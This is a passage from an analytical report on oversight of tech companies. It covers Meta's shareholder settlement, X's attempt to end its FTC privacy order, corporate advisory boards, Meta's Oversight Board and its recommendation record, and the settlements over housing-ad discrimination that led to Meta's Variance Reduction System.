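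The 2012 order was central to the case. Delaware law makes it hard to hold directors liable for poor business decisions, but directors can be liable if they knowingly let a company break the law or consciously ignore signs that it is doing so. A consent order gives the board written notice of specific duties, which makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance.

The trial opened in July 2025. One former director, Jeffrey Zients, testified that the board had not paid more to protect Zuckerberg. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify, and disclosed the amount, $190 million, in November. The money goes to Meta because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The settlement is large for this kind of case but only about 2% of what the shareholders had sought. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the directors had ignored the order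 or overpaid to shield Zuckerberg.

### Twitter's order and its new owner

Twitter's second order concerned a practice that the FTC had also found at Facebook. Between 2013 and 2019, more than 140 million people gave Twitter a phone number or email address after it told them it needed these to secure their accounts. Twitter also matched these details against advertisers' customer lists to target advertisements at those people. It disclosed this in October 2019, and in May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, about 3% of its 2021 revenue.

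The new order required Twitter to let users secure their accounts without a phone number, and to add a privacy programme to the security programme it had been required to run since 2011. In August 2022 newspapers published a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who alleged that the company had never complied with the 2011 order and that about half its employees could access sensitive systems. Twitter called his allegations inaccurate.

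Elon Musk took control of Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff within days. The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 or 10 November. That week The Verge published a company lawyer's message warning colleagues that engineers might have to certify compliance with the order themselves, at personal legal risk. The accounting firm EY resigned as Twitter's assessor early in 2023.

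In December 2022 Musk gave a group of outside writers access to internal records for the "Twitter Files", a series of articles on how the company had moderated content. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, described what happened inside the company in a February 2024 letter to Congress:

1. Musk told staff to give the writers full access to everything at Twitter, with no limits.
2. Staff assigned them company laptops and internal accounts, and planned to give them more extensive access than an ordinary employee had.
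3. Longtime security employees objected that this could expose users' private information and violate the FTC's order.
4. The writers did not get direct access. Twitter employees looked up material for them instead.

Public evidence very rarely shows a consent order changing a decision as people make it. Khan had a reason to favor this account, because she was answering a congressional committee that accused the FTC of harassing Musk. But the FTC based the account on sworn testimony and company documents. Security staff at most companies would object to giving outsiders such access, so these employees might have objected without the order. Yet their employer had just dismissed thousands of people, and the order gave them a legal reason to resist the owner's instruction.

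The order therefore constrained Twitter but placed little burden on it. The writers still published their articles, and the company lost no revenue. Users benefited because outsiders couldn't search private messages and account details on their own.

The order had much less effect on a product that Musk wanted to launch quickly. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue checkmark as part of a subscription, Twitter Blue, and impostors immediately took advantage. In a September 2023 court filing, the Justice Department cited a former employee's testimony that the company had launched the service too fast to follow its usual security and privacy review process. The security employees had only needed to deny a few writers a login, but stopping Twitter Blue would have delayed a new source of revenue.

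### X's attempt to end the order

X asked a federal court in July 2023 to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The judge refused that November. In May 2026 X tried again, this time asking the FTC, where only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) argues that everyone responsible for the original failures has left and that the company has never violated the 2022 order. It puts the cost of compliance at nearly $17 million, or about $4 million a year, and contends that the order takes engineers away from work on artificial intelligence. X also objects that the FTC used document demands to ask about the Twitter Files and other free speech matters.

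The best evidence for the petition is a report by FTI Consulting, the assessor that replaced EY. According to X, the report found no material noncompliance from May 2023 to May 2025. FTI had to test the controls, so its report is stronger evidence than PwC's early reports on Facebook. But X hired FTI, and the assessment period began after the turmoil of Musk's first months. The departure of the old executives is a weak argument for ending oversight. The executives cited in the petition include the privacy, security and compliance chiefs, whose resignations were one reason to worry about the company's compliance.

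The FTC (2026) accepted public comments on the petition until 2 July. Twelve states led by Iowa supported X's petition, while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) also objected, warning that ending the order would look like a political favour to a company connected to the Trump administration. A letter released by Senator Markey's office pointed out that the FTC had approved the order unanimously and that its two Republican members had called it an "excellent settlement".

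The commissioners have announced no decision, so X's duties still run until 2042. But in December 2025 they set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, under the same government AI plan that X now cites. Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move, FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order* explains that the plan requires the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

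## Oversight boards and advisory councils (2016 to 2026)

Laura Murphy's work for Airbnb and Facebook ended when she delivered her reports. Companies also set up standing panels of outsiders, which could in principle monitor them for years, but most of these panels could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board is the main exception, because the company has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts.

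### Four panels that could only advise

In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind appointed nine unpaid public figures to review its health business. DeepMind had received about 1.6 million patients' records from a London hospital trust to build Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the trust had broken the law by sharing them. The reviewers could question staff and pay for their own investigations, and they hired a firm to test DeepMind's security. In June 2018 they asked DeepMind to explain its business model and to secure its independence from Google's parent company, Alphabet. That November Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team, which ended the panel.

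On 26 March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to a council on AI that was to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after naming its members, who had not yet met, reviewed a project or made any requests.

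Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more useful board. From 2018 it showed members products still in development. In 2019 they advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 they voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive then announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

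Twitter's Trust and Safety Council began in 2016 with about 40 organisations and had grown to roughly 100 members by 2022. Twitter staff briefed members on planned rules and products but didn't ask them to review individual cases. In 2019 some members wrote to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, complaining that the company had stopped consulting them. Under Elon Musk, Twitter dissolved the council by email in December 2022, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting.

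Of the four, only Axon's board clearly constrained its company. Axon gave up facial recognition on its body cameras, a feature that police departments might have paid for, although the technology was also unreliable at the time. The restraint outlasted the board, but only until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

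In January 2018, Noah Feldman, a law professor, suggested to Facebook's executives that the company create a kind of supreme court to counter pressure for censorship. Mark Zuckerberg raised the idea in public that April, just over a week before Congress first questioned him, and announced the plan formally in November. Douek (2024) argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that Meta mainly wanted legitimacy. Users and politicians might accept a disputed decision more readily if it came from independent people who explained their reasons.

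The Oversight Board's members include former judges, law professors and journalists. An irrevocable trust pays for their work, so Meta can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Meta put in $130 million when it launched the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In 2024 it promised at least $35 million a year through 2027. Meta still decides whether to fund the Board beyond its existing commitments.

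A typical case goes through these steps:

1. A user appeals to Meta and loses, then appeals to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of Board members picks a few cases, favouring those that raise a difficult question or affect many people.
3. If Meta now admits that it made a mistake, the Board can publish a short summary decision.
4. Otherwise a panel of five members questions Meta, invites public comments and drafts a ruling, which a majority of the Board must approve.
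5. Meta carries out the ruling. It should also apply it to identical posts in a similar context where it can.
6. If the ruling includes recommendations on policy, Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days. It is free to decline them.

Only the Oversight Board's ruling on the post is binding, and its charter provides no way to enforce that ruling. The Board says Meta has kept its promise to follow these rulings. Following them helps the people whose posts are restored, but there are very few of them. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half were summary decisions, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report*.

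Even the number of appeals is small compared with the amount of content Meta moderates. In 2022 the Board received about 3,500 appeals a day. By Douek's calculation, Meta was acting on 35.6 million pieces of content a day at the end of that year, or roughly 10,000 for each appeal. She also compares the Board with the European Court of Human Rights, the only international human rights court with a comparable budget. In 2021 the court reviewed about 36,000 cases and the Board decided twenty. The comparison is a little unfair, because the court rejects most applications with very brief reasons, but the Board has routinely missed its own deadlines.

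Meta kept most of its business outside the Board's reach. According to Douek, the Board couldn't review decisions about advertising, groups or events, or about how the company's algorithms promote posts. Users couldn't ask it to restore a disabled account. Until Meta changed the rules in April 2021, they also couldn't challenge a decision to leave a post up. Douek compares the Board to courts in authoritarian states, where rulers sometimes allow judges real independence but keep important subjects away from them.

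### Trump's suspension and the cross-check programme

The Board's best-known case concerned Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The company itself asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate one. Facebook set the suspension at two years and let Trump back in early 2023.

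The ruling probably affected the outcome, since Facebook had set no end date before the Board demanded a defined penalty. But the Board returned the hardest question, whether Trump should be on the platform at all, to Facebook, which had asked for help with it. Douek sees this kind of avoidance as a pattern in the Board's most controversial cases.

Facebook also refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions in the case, including some about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The company did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before removal, until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the usual process. Facebook then said the programme applied to a small number of decisions.

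In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from documents that Frances Haugen had taken, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board, which depends on Meta for nearly all its information about the company's systems, learned the programme's true scale from this report. The next month it complained publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook admitted that its description of cross-check had been misleading and asked the Board to review the programme.

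Meta acknowledged to the Oversight Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or even months while they waited for review. After a thorough inquiry, the Board made 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them in full or in part. It refused to add labels that would have let outsiders identify the accounts that got this protection.

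*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that for 90% of the review tasks Meta created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve them was 96% shorter than in the previous half-year. The figure comes from Meta, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and faster reviews require staff or better systems. Haugen's leak might have forced Meta to fix the backlog even without the Board. The Board contributed by turning the scandal into specific demands and repeatedly asking Meta about them.

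Meta can also withdraw a question it has asked the Board. In 2022 it requested advice on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, then cancelled the request because of the risk to its employees. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* points out that Russia had been threatening platform employees for months before Meta asked, though it also calls the situation no-win.

### The 75% implementation rate

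The Board has published more than 200 decisions, but its recommendations affect far more people. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. The Board says in its five-year review that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The trade publication Social Media Today repeated the figure in 2026 as the share that Meta had "ultimately implemented".

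The Board's annual report gives a nearly identical figure, 74%, but defines it much more loosely. The 74% includes recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on or describes as work it already does. The report breaks down 315 recommendations by their status in August 2025, so the rate can be calculated under stricter definitions.

| What counts as implemented | Recommendations | Share |
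|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| The above, plus partial implementation shown by published information | 107 | 34% |
| The above, plus work that Meta says it has done or already does, without published proof | 154 | 49% |
| The above, plus work in progress | 243 | 77% |

The last figure is slightly above the advertised 74%, perhaps because the Board calculated the two at different times. Meta had declined 46 of the other 72 recommendations and omitted or reframed the remaining 26.

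It is odd to count "work Meta already does" as a success for the Board, since the recommendation didn't cause the work if Meta was already doing it, and the answer is a refusal if Meta wasn't. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* shows that the company gave this answer in May 2026, for example, when the Board asked it to look for dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for signals from outside partners. The Board probably wouldn't have made the recommendation if it had thought Meta was doing this well.

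Meta also uses the word "complete" loosely. In its report for the second half of 2025, it put 21 recommendations in this category, but at least four had not met the test set by the Board. One concerned CrowdTangle, the research tool that Meta closed in 2024. The Board had asked Meta to give CrowdTangle's former users access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, within three weeks of applying, and to prove it with a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share a list, citing privacy, and pointed to a new application portal.

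The Board had also wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said the replacement let them continue their work. Meta described its contacts with users and its public log of product changes, but reported no survey result. It then declared the recommendation complete and said it would give no further updates.

The 75% figure mostly measures how often Meta responds with something other than a refusal. The Board deserves some credit for the stricter categories, since it collects its own evidence and publishes unfavorable results. The 60 documented changes are a substantial record for a body that can't order any of them.

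### What changed for users

The effect on people's posts is a better measure of the Board's work. Meta has published assessments, based mostly on its internal data, of twelve changes it made in response to the Board.

The most quoted result concerns the 2022 protests in Iran, during which Meta removed posts with a slogan against the country's supreme leader, "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei". The Board ruled in January 2023 that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei" and that it wasn't a credible threat. Meta agreed to allow the phrase in the context of the protests. The number of Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29%, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts before and after the change.

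Following the same accounts was sensible because it keeps new accounts from inflating the result, but it can't distinguish fewer removals from more protest. Suppose these accounts wrote 1,000 posts with the slogan before the change and Meta removed 225, leaving 775. If they wrote another 1,000 afterwards and Meta removed none, visible posts would rise by 29%. They would rise by the same amount if Meta had never removed any and the accounts had written 29% more. The share of these posts that Meta removed before and after the change would distinguish the two explanations, but the published result doesn't include it.

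The Board produced a similar figure itself for the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word about people it considered dangerous, and it removed more posts for this word than for any other. In 2024 Meta largely accepted the Board's advice to end the blanket ban. The Board used the Meta Content Library to compare March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and found that daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

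This evidence is more independent than the Iranian figure because the Board's own staff collected it, but its timing makes it hard to interpret. Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah in late September 2024 and the leader of Hamas in October, and many of their supporters would have called them martyrs whatever Meta's rules were. Still, when a company stops automatically removing a common word, more posts containing it should stay up, though how many more is uncertain.

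Meta's new treatment of first offences is easier to assess because there are direct counts of the users it helped. Since early 2025, a user who breaks a less serious rule for the first time can complete a short lesson to avoid a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. The Board had proposed something like this in its first policy opinion. In three months, nearly 3 million people began the lesson and more than 80% finished it, so well over 2 million avoided a strike. However, the change probably cost Meta little, and the company gains when people keep posting.

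Meta began labelling AI-generated images and videos in 2024 after the Board recommended it. In 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook but clicked for more information on only 6 million, or less than 2%. The label alone may be enough for most people, but these figures don't show whether it made anyone less likely to be fooled.

The Board also persuaded Meta to let people explain their posts when they appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hate speech, and 80% of those users added an explanation. According to Douek, Meta had earlier said that only 2% of such information was useful. Nobody has published how many more appeals succeed because users can add explanations.

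### January 2025

Meta announced looser rules on hateful content and the end of its fact-checking in the United States on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. Users could now call gay people mentally ill, for example, or refer to women as "household objects or property". Zuckerberg said the old approach had caused too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company published no error rates to support this.

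Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* confirms that Meta hadn't consulted the Board. Although the Board could demand an explanation for the removal of a single cartoon, its rules didn't require Meta to consult it before rewriting the rule behind thousands of the company's decisions.

The Board responded mildly at first and welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. It was much more critical on 23 April, in its first rulings since the changes. It said that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had published nothing about any earlier study of the effects on human rights. Meta said in a later human rights report that it had assessed the risks in advance. The Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up posts about transgender people's use of bathrooms, but ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs. The Board also made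 17 recommendations.

Meta told Reuters that it welcomed the decisions to leave up or restore content, but didn't mention the orders to remove posts. It responded formally in June 2025. The Board had asked it to study how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people and people in poorer regions, reduce those risks and report every six months. Meta said it was "assessing feasibility". It gave the same answer to a request to edit one sentence of its policy to remove the word "transgenderism". When Meta updated its list a year later, it still hadn't decided on any of these requests and described them all as "in progress".

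The Board therefore had no visible effect on the policy. It might have persuaded Meta to correct its decisions on individual posts at the edges of the new rules, but not to restore the old rules. Other pressure on Meta was much stronger. Conservatives had criticised its moderation for years, and Zuckerberg was trying to repair his relationship with a president who could seriously damage the company.

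### The Board's frustrations and its critics

The Board published its mostly confident five-year review in December 2025, calling Meta "a more accountable, more transparent and better-informed company" because of the Board's work. But it also admitted to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", and said it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

Outside critics were blunter. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group in Brussels, said that moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. In his view, effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports both his comments and the Board's. In Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025), a spokesperson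 for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a protest group, had already called on the Oversight Board's members to resign together. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* credits the Board with some good work but criticizes it for hearing too few cases and sometimes taking most of a year to decide one.

Penfrat is right that the Board lacks power, but the decline he describes isn't good evidence that the Board failed, because moderation might have got worse faster without it. A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta for a few days, as Axon's board embarrassed Axon, but it would have ended a form of independent appeal. Users in the EU could still have taken disputes to outside bodies certified under the DSA, but most of Meta's users live elsewhere. Douek, one of the Board's more careful critics, thinks it is a real improvement on leaving everything to Zuckerberg.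 She also thinks this is a low bar, and that the Board encourages people to judge it by its procedures because it has little evidence about users' lives.

### A smaller budget in 2026

When the Board rebuked Meta in April 2025, its co-chair Paolo Carozza told Reuters he had no reason to think the company had soured on it. A year later, Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028, according to sources quoted in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board.

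The two sides reached a compromise in May. Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running for another year, through 2028, and Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases. The added money is about a third of the minimum Meta had promised for each year from 2025 to 2027, though the trust may have savings to add to it. There is no public evidence that Meta cut the budget to punish the Board, and Meta was cutting costs elsewhere to pay for AI. But the Board's members now know that Meta has considered closing it.

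The Oversight Board has looked for work beyond Meta. Its *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urges all platforms to accept some form of outside scrutiny in the era of AI. Meta had so far declined to let the Board proceed with plans to serve other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

Meta widened the Board's remit with a 2026 pilot that lets it review decisions to disable accounts, as well as individual posts. Users had long complained about losing accounts, which can mean losing years of photos or a small business's customers. The pilot addresses one of the clearest gaps in the Board's original design, although Meta can easily end it.

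### Community Notes outside the United States

Meta replaced American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short notes to add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm publishes it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In November 2025 Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it extended the system abroad.

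Meta asked the Oversight Board a narrow question about expanding Community Notes, which didn't cover whether the system worked in the United States or whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers elsewhere. Meta gave the Board some overall figures in confidence, but not the detailed data needed to judge how the system performed. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, dated 26 March 2026, therefore gives conditions instead of a list of countries. It says Meta should at first leave out countries with repressive governments, a history of organised disinformation, or a continuing crisis or conflict. It also says Meta should send the Board its criteria every six months, with evidence of how it has applied them.

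The members went somewhat beyond the question and doubted that Community Notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because volunteers' notes often appear late and the system publishes few. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, welcomed this conclusion, though some of its members have a financial interest in Meta's fact-checking contracts.

Meta replied on 5 June, eleven days after the 60-day deadline. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to implement the advice "in part" and to update the Board on "any criteria we consider". This is weaker than promising a regular report with evidence about each country.

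In September 2026 Meta announced a test of Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company was suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta wanted Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). It had earlier told the Oversight Board that Community Notes and fact-checking served distinct purposes.

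The Board's co-chairs objected within days. In a statement on 10 September, they noted that some of the sixteen countries had the risks the Board had warned about, and that the Board had yet to receive the first report on Meta's criteria (Oversight Board, 2026). They asked Meta to publish data on the American programme before expanding it and not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking. Meta could fairly answer that the Board itself had recommended careful testing and that a test isn't a full launch, but the criteria would have been most useful before Meta chose the countries.

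The figures Meta did publish show why the Board wanted more. After a year and a half in the United States, Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors and had published about 50,000 notes, or only about 90 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 notes per contributor. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, so a few notes must reach very large audiences. These figures don't show how many misleading posts went without a note, or how long people had been sharing a post before a note appeared.

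The Board had a similar complaint about elections. In 2023, after supporters of Brazil's defeated president attacked government buildings, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and publish the results. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had carried out the recommendation, with a framework of eight "pillars". In its five-year review, the Board called this a positive step, although its members hadn't yet seen the framework in use.

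In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement. It also mistakenly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign for re-election. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why cross-check, Meta's programme for preventing such mistakes, hadn't protected No Kings. The board's co-chairs wrote that Meta often published how many advertisements it had stored or accounts it had removed, but still had no public measure of whether its election work succeeded.

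## Housing discrimination in Facebook's advertising (2016 to 2026)

From 2023, Meta's housing advertising had to meet public numerical targets, unlike its election work. Establishing those targets took more than six years of journalism, lawsuits and academic research.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in the sale, rental and advertising of homes. On Facebook, discrimination can occur both in targeting, when the advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement, and in delivery, when Facebook's software chooses which of those people see it. Facebook's early reforms dealt almost entirely with targeting.

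### The promise of 2016

In October 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. The advertisement excluded users with an "ethnic affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook sorted users into these groups by the pages and posts they liked, without asking their race. Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes.

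Facebook announced the next month that it would stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, jobs and credit. In February 2017 it said that new software would help it recognise such advertisements. That November ProPublica tested Facebook again by buying dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved them all, and took longer than three minutes for only one. It admitted that its enforcement had failed and temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding people by ethnic affinity.

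The promise therefore made little difference in its first year. Facebook had relied on software to spot housing advertisements, and apparently nobody had tested it the way ProPublica did, although the test cost little and needed no special access. Facebook made its first binding commitment in July 2018, when it agreed with Washington state's attorney general to stop advertisers nationwide from excluding people by race, religion and other protected traits in several kinds of advertising, including housing. The state's investigators had submitted their own test advertisements, and Facebook had approved those too.

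### The 2019 settlement

In March 2019 Facebook settled five legal cases brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union, a trade union and others. It paid just under $5 million and agreed to stricter rules for housing, job and credit advertisements. Advertisers had to place these through a separate system, where they couldn't target by age, gender or postcode, or target an area within less than 15 miles of an address. Facebook also had to let anyone search the housing advertisements running on its platform.

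These rules made it impossible to repeat ProPublica's test in the same form, and they hurt Facebook's business by limiting the precise targeting it sold. The change also lasted. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta required the company to maintain the limits on housing advertisements in place since December 2019.

The 2019 settlement's weakness was that it left ad delivery almost unchanged, since Facebook promised only to study whether its delivery algorithms were biased. Nine days after the parties announced the settlement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination in both ad targeting and delivery.

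### Why delivery stayed skewed

Each time a user opens Facebook, advertisements compete in an automatic auction for space on the screen. Facebook chooses the winner based on both the bid and how likely the user is to respond, which it predicts from past behaviour. If men have clicked on lumber jobs more often than women, the software will tend to show lumber jobs to men, even if the employer wants to reach everyone.

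Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors developed the first method for separating this effect from the advertiser's choices, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali's team ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Facebook reports the region of the people who see an advertisement but not their race, so the team used voter records to build audiences with Black voters from some regions and white voters from others.

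The researchers' advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The racial makeup of the audience also varied between housing advertisements. The researchers then made the pictures almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. Delivery remained skewed, which shows that Facebook's software was producing at least part of the effect before any user could react to the picture.

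Ali's team ran these tests before the 2019 limits took effect, but their targeting was already neutral, so limits on targeting wouldn't have changed the results. Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann confirmed this in 2021. They reported that Facebook showed ads for delivery-driver jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, to a more male audience than ads for similar jobs at Instacart, whose workers are mostly women. They found no such gap on LinkedIn, so a large platform could apparently avoid it.

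Facebook's Lookalike Audience tool took an advertiser's list of customers and found users who resembled them. Because of the settlement, Facebook replaced it for housing, job and credit ads with the Special Ad Audience, which ignored age, gender and postcode. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the new tool's audiences were nearly as skewed by gender and age as the old one's, and somewhat less skewed by race. The new tool could still find mostly men for an advertiser with mostly male customers, because much of a person's activity on Facebook is related to gender.

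Facebook appears to have complied with the 2019 settlement, but the results still differed by gender after it removed gender from the software's inputs. By 2020 the auditors Facebook had hired to examine its civil rights record were also pressing it about biased algorithms. Facebook made no comparable change to how it delivered ads until the government sued.

### The 2022 settlement

The US Department of Justice filed its lawsuit against Meta and the settlement together on 21 June 2022, and a judge approved the settlement six days later. The department alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by protected traits and built algorithms that relied on them, which is disparate treatment. It also alleged disparate impact, meaning that the algorithms affected groups differently whatever Meta intended. Meta denied wrongdoing.

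The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the US Department of Justice's page on the case. That was about half a minute of Meta's revenue. The other terms were far more demanding. Meta had to stop using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing by the end of 2022. It also had to give the government 30 days to object before adding any new targeting option for housing, and a judge would settle disagreements. The most important term required Meta to build a system to reduce the skew in ad delivery.

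The parties had not yet agreed on targets for how well the system must work. If they failed to agree by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its lawsuit. They agreed after a short extension. The US Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the judge on 9 January 2023 and confirmed that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

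Meta called its solution the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It works as follows:

1. The advertiser labels an advertisement as housing. Meta also checks for housing advertisements without the label and refuses to run them.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on its platforms in the past 30 days. Someone who saw 200 advertisements in that time counts twice as much as someone who saw 100.
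3. As the advertisement runs, Meta counts its impressions (the times it appears on a screen) by sex and by estimated race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the racial totals to protect privacy.
4. It compares each group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience. The variance is half the sum of the differences.
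5. If the variance is too high, software raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the shares closer together. It then measures again.

In an invented example, a landlord advertises a flat, and the audience changes like this:

| Group | Eligible audience | First 1,000 impressions | All 2,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 72% | 62% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 12% | 17% |
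| African American | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| Other | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Variance | | 12% | 2% |

After 1,000 impressions, the differences are 12, 6, 6 and 0 points. The variance is half their sum of 24, or 12%, so 120 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from white users to Hispanic and African American users for the shares to match.

The VRS corrects the gap by adjusting bids in the auction. Meta scores each advertisement by multiplying the bid by the chance that the user will respond and adding a score for quality. Suppose the landlord bids $10, the chance of a click is 1% and the quality score is 0.02. The total is 0.12, and the landlord loses to a rival that scores 0.13. If the VRS raises the bid to $12, the total becomes 0.14 and the landlord wins. The software that chooses the adjustment doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance,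 and it has learned from past data which adjustments tend to close the gap.

### The targets and the results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stayed within 10% and within 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. This table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

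| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

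Slightly lower targets applied when Meta counted every advertisement with at least 300 impressions, and it met those as well.

The outside reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement barred anyone who had already worked on the case for either party from serving as reviewer. Every four months, Guidehouse checked whether Meta had met the targets. If Meta missed them, it had to explain why and fix the problem. After two misses in a row, the dispute could go to the judge, who could order any remedy the law allowed.

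Guidehouse's review clearly improved on that of PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had tested Facebook's privacy programme against statements Facebook wrote itself. Guidehouse had fixed public numbers to check, and the Justice Department published Guidehouse's reports. But Guidehouse still relied on Meta for each advertisement's impression totals, which it used to recalculate the variance and coverage. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta's calculations were correct but not that the totals were accurate.

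Guidehouse went somewhat further by inventing users and advertisements and having Meta's system process them 30 times. The privacy noise greatly affected the results. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% on the same underlying data. On average, though, the noise made Meta's results look worse, cutting the share of advertisements within 5% from 54% to 33%. It therefore probably doesn't explain Meta's success, although Guidehouse's 2024 report identified some conditions in which it could make the company's results look better.

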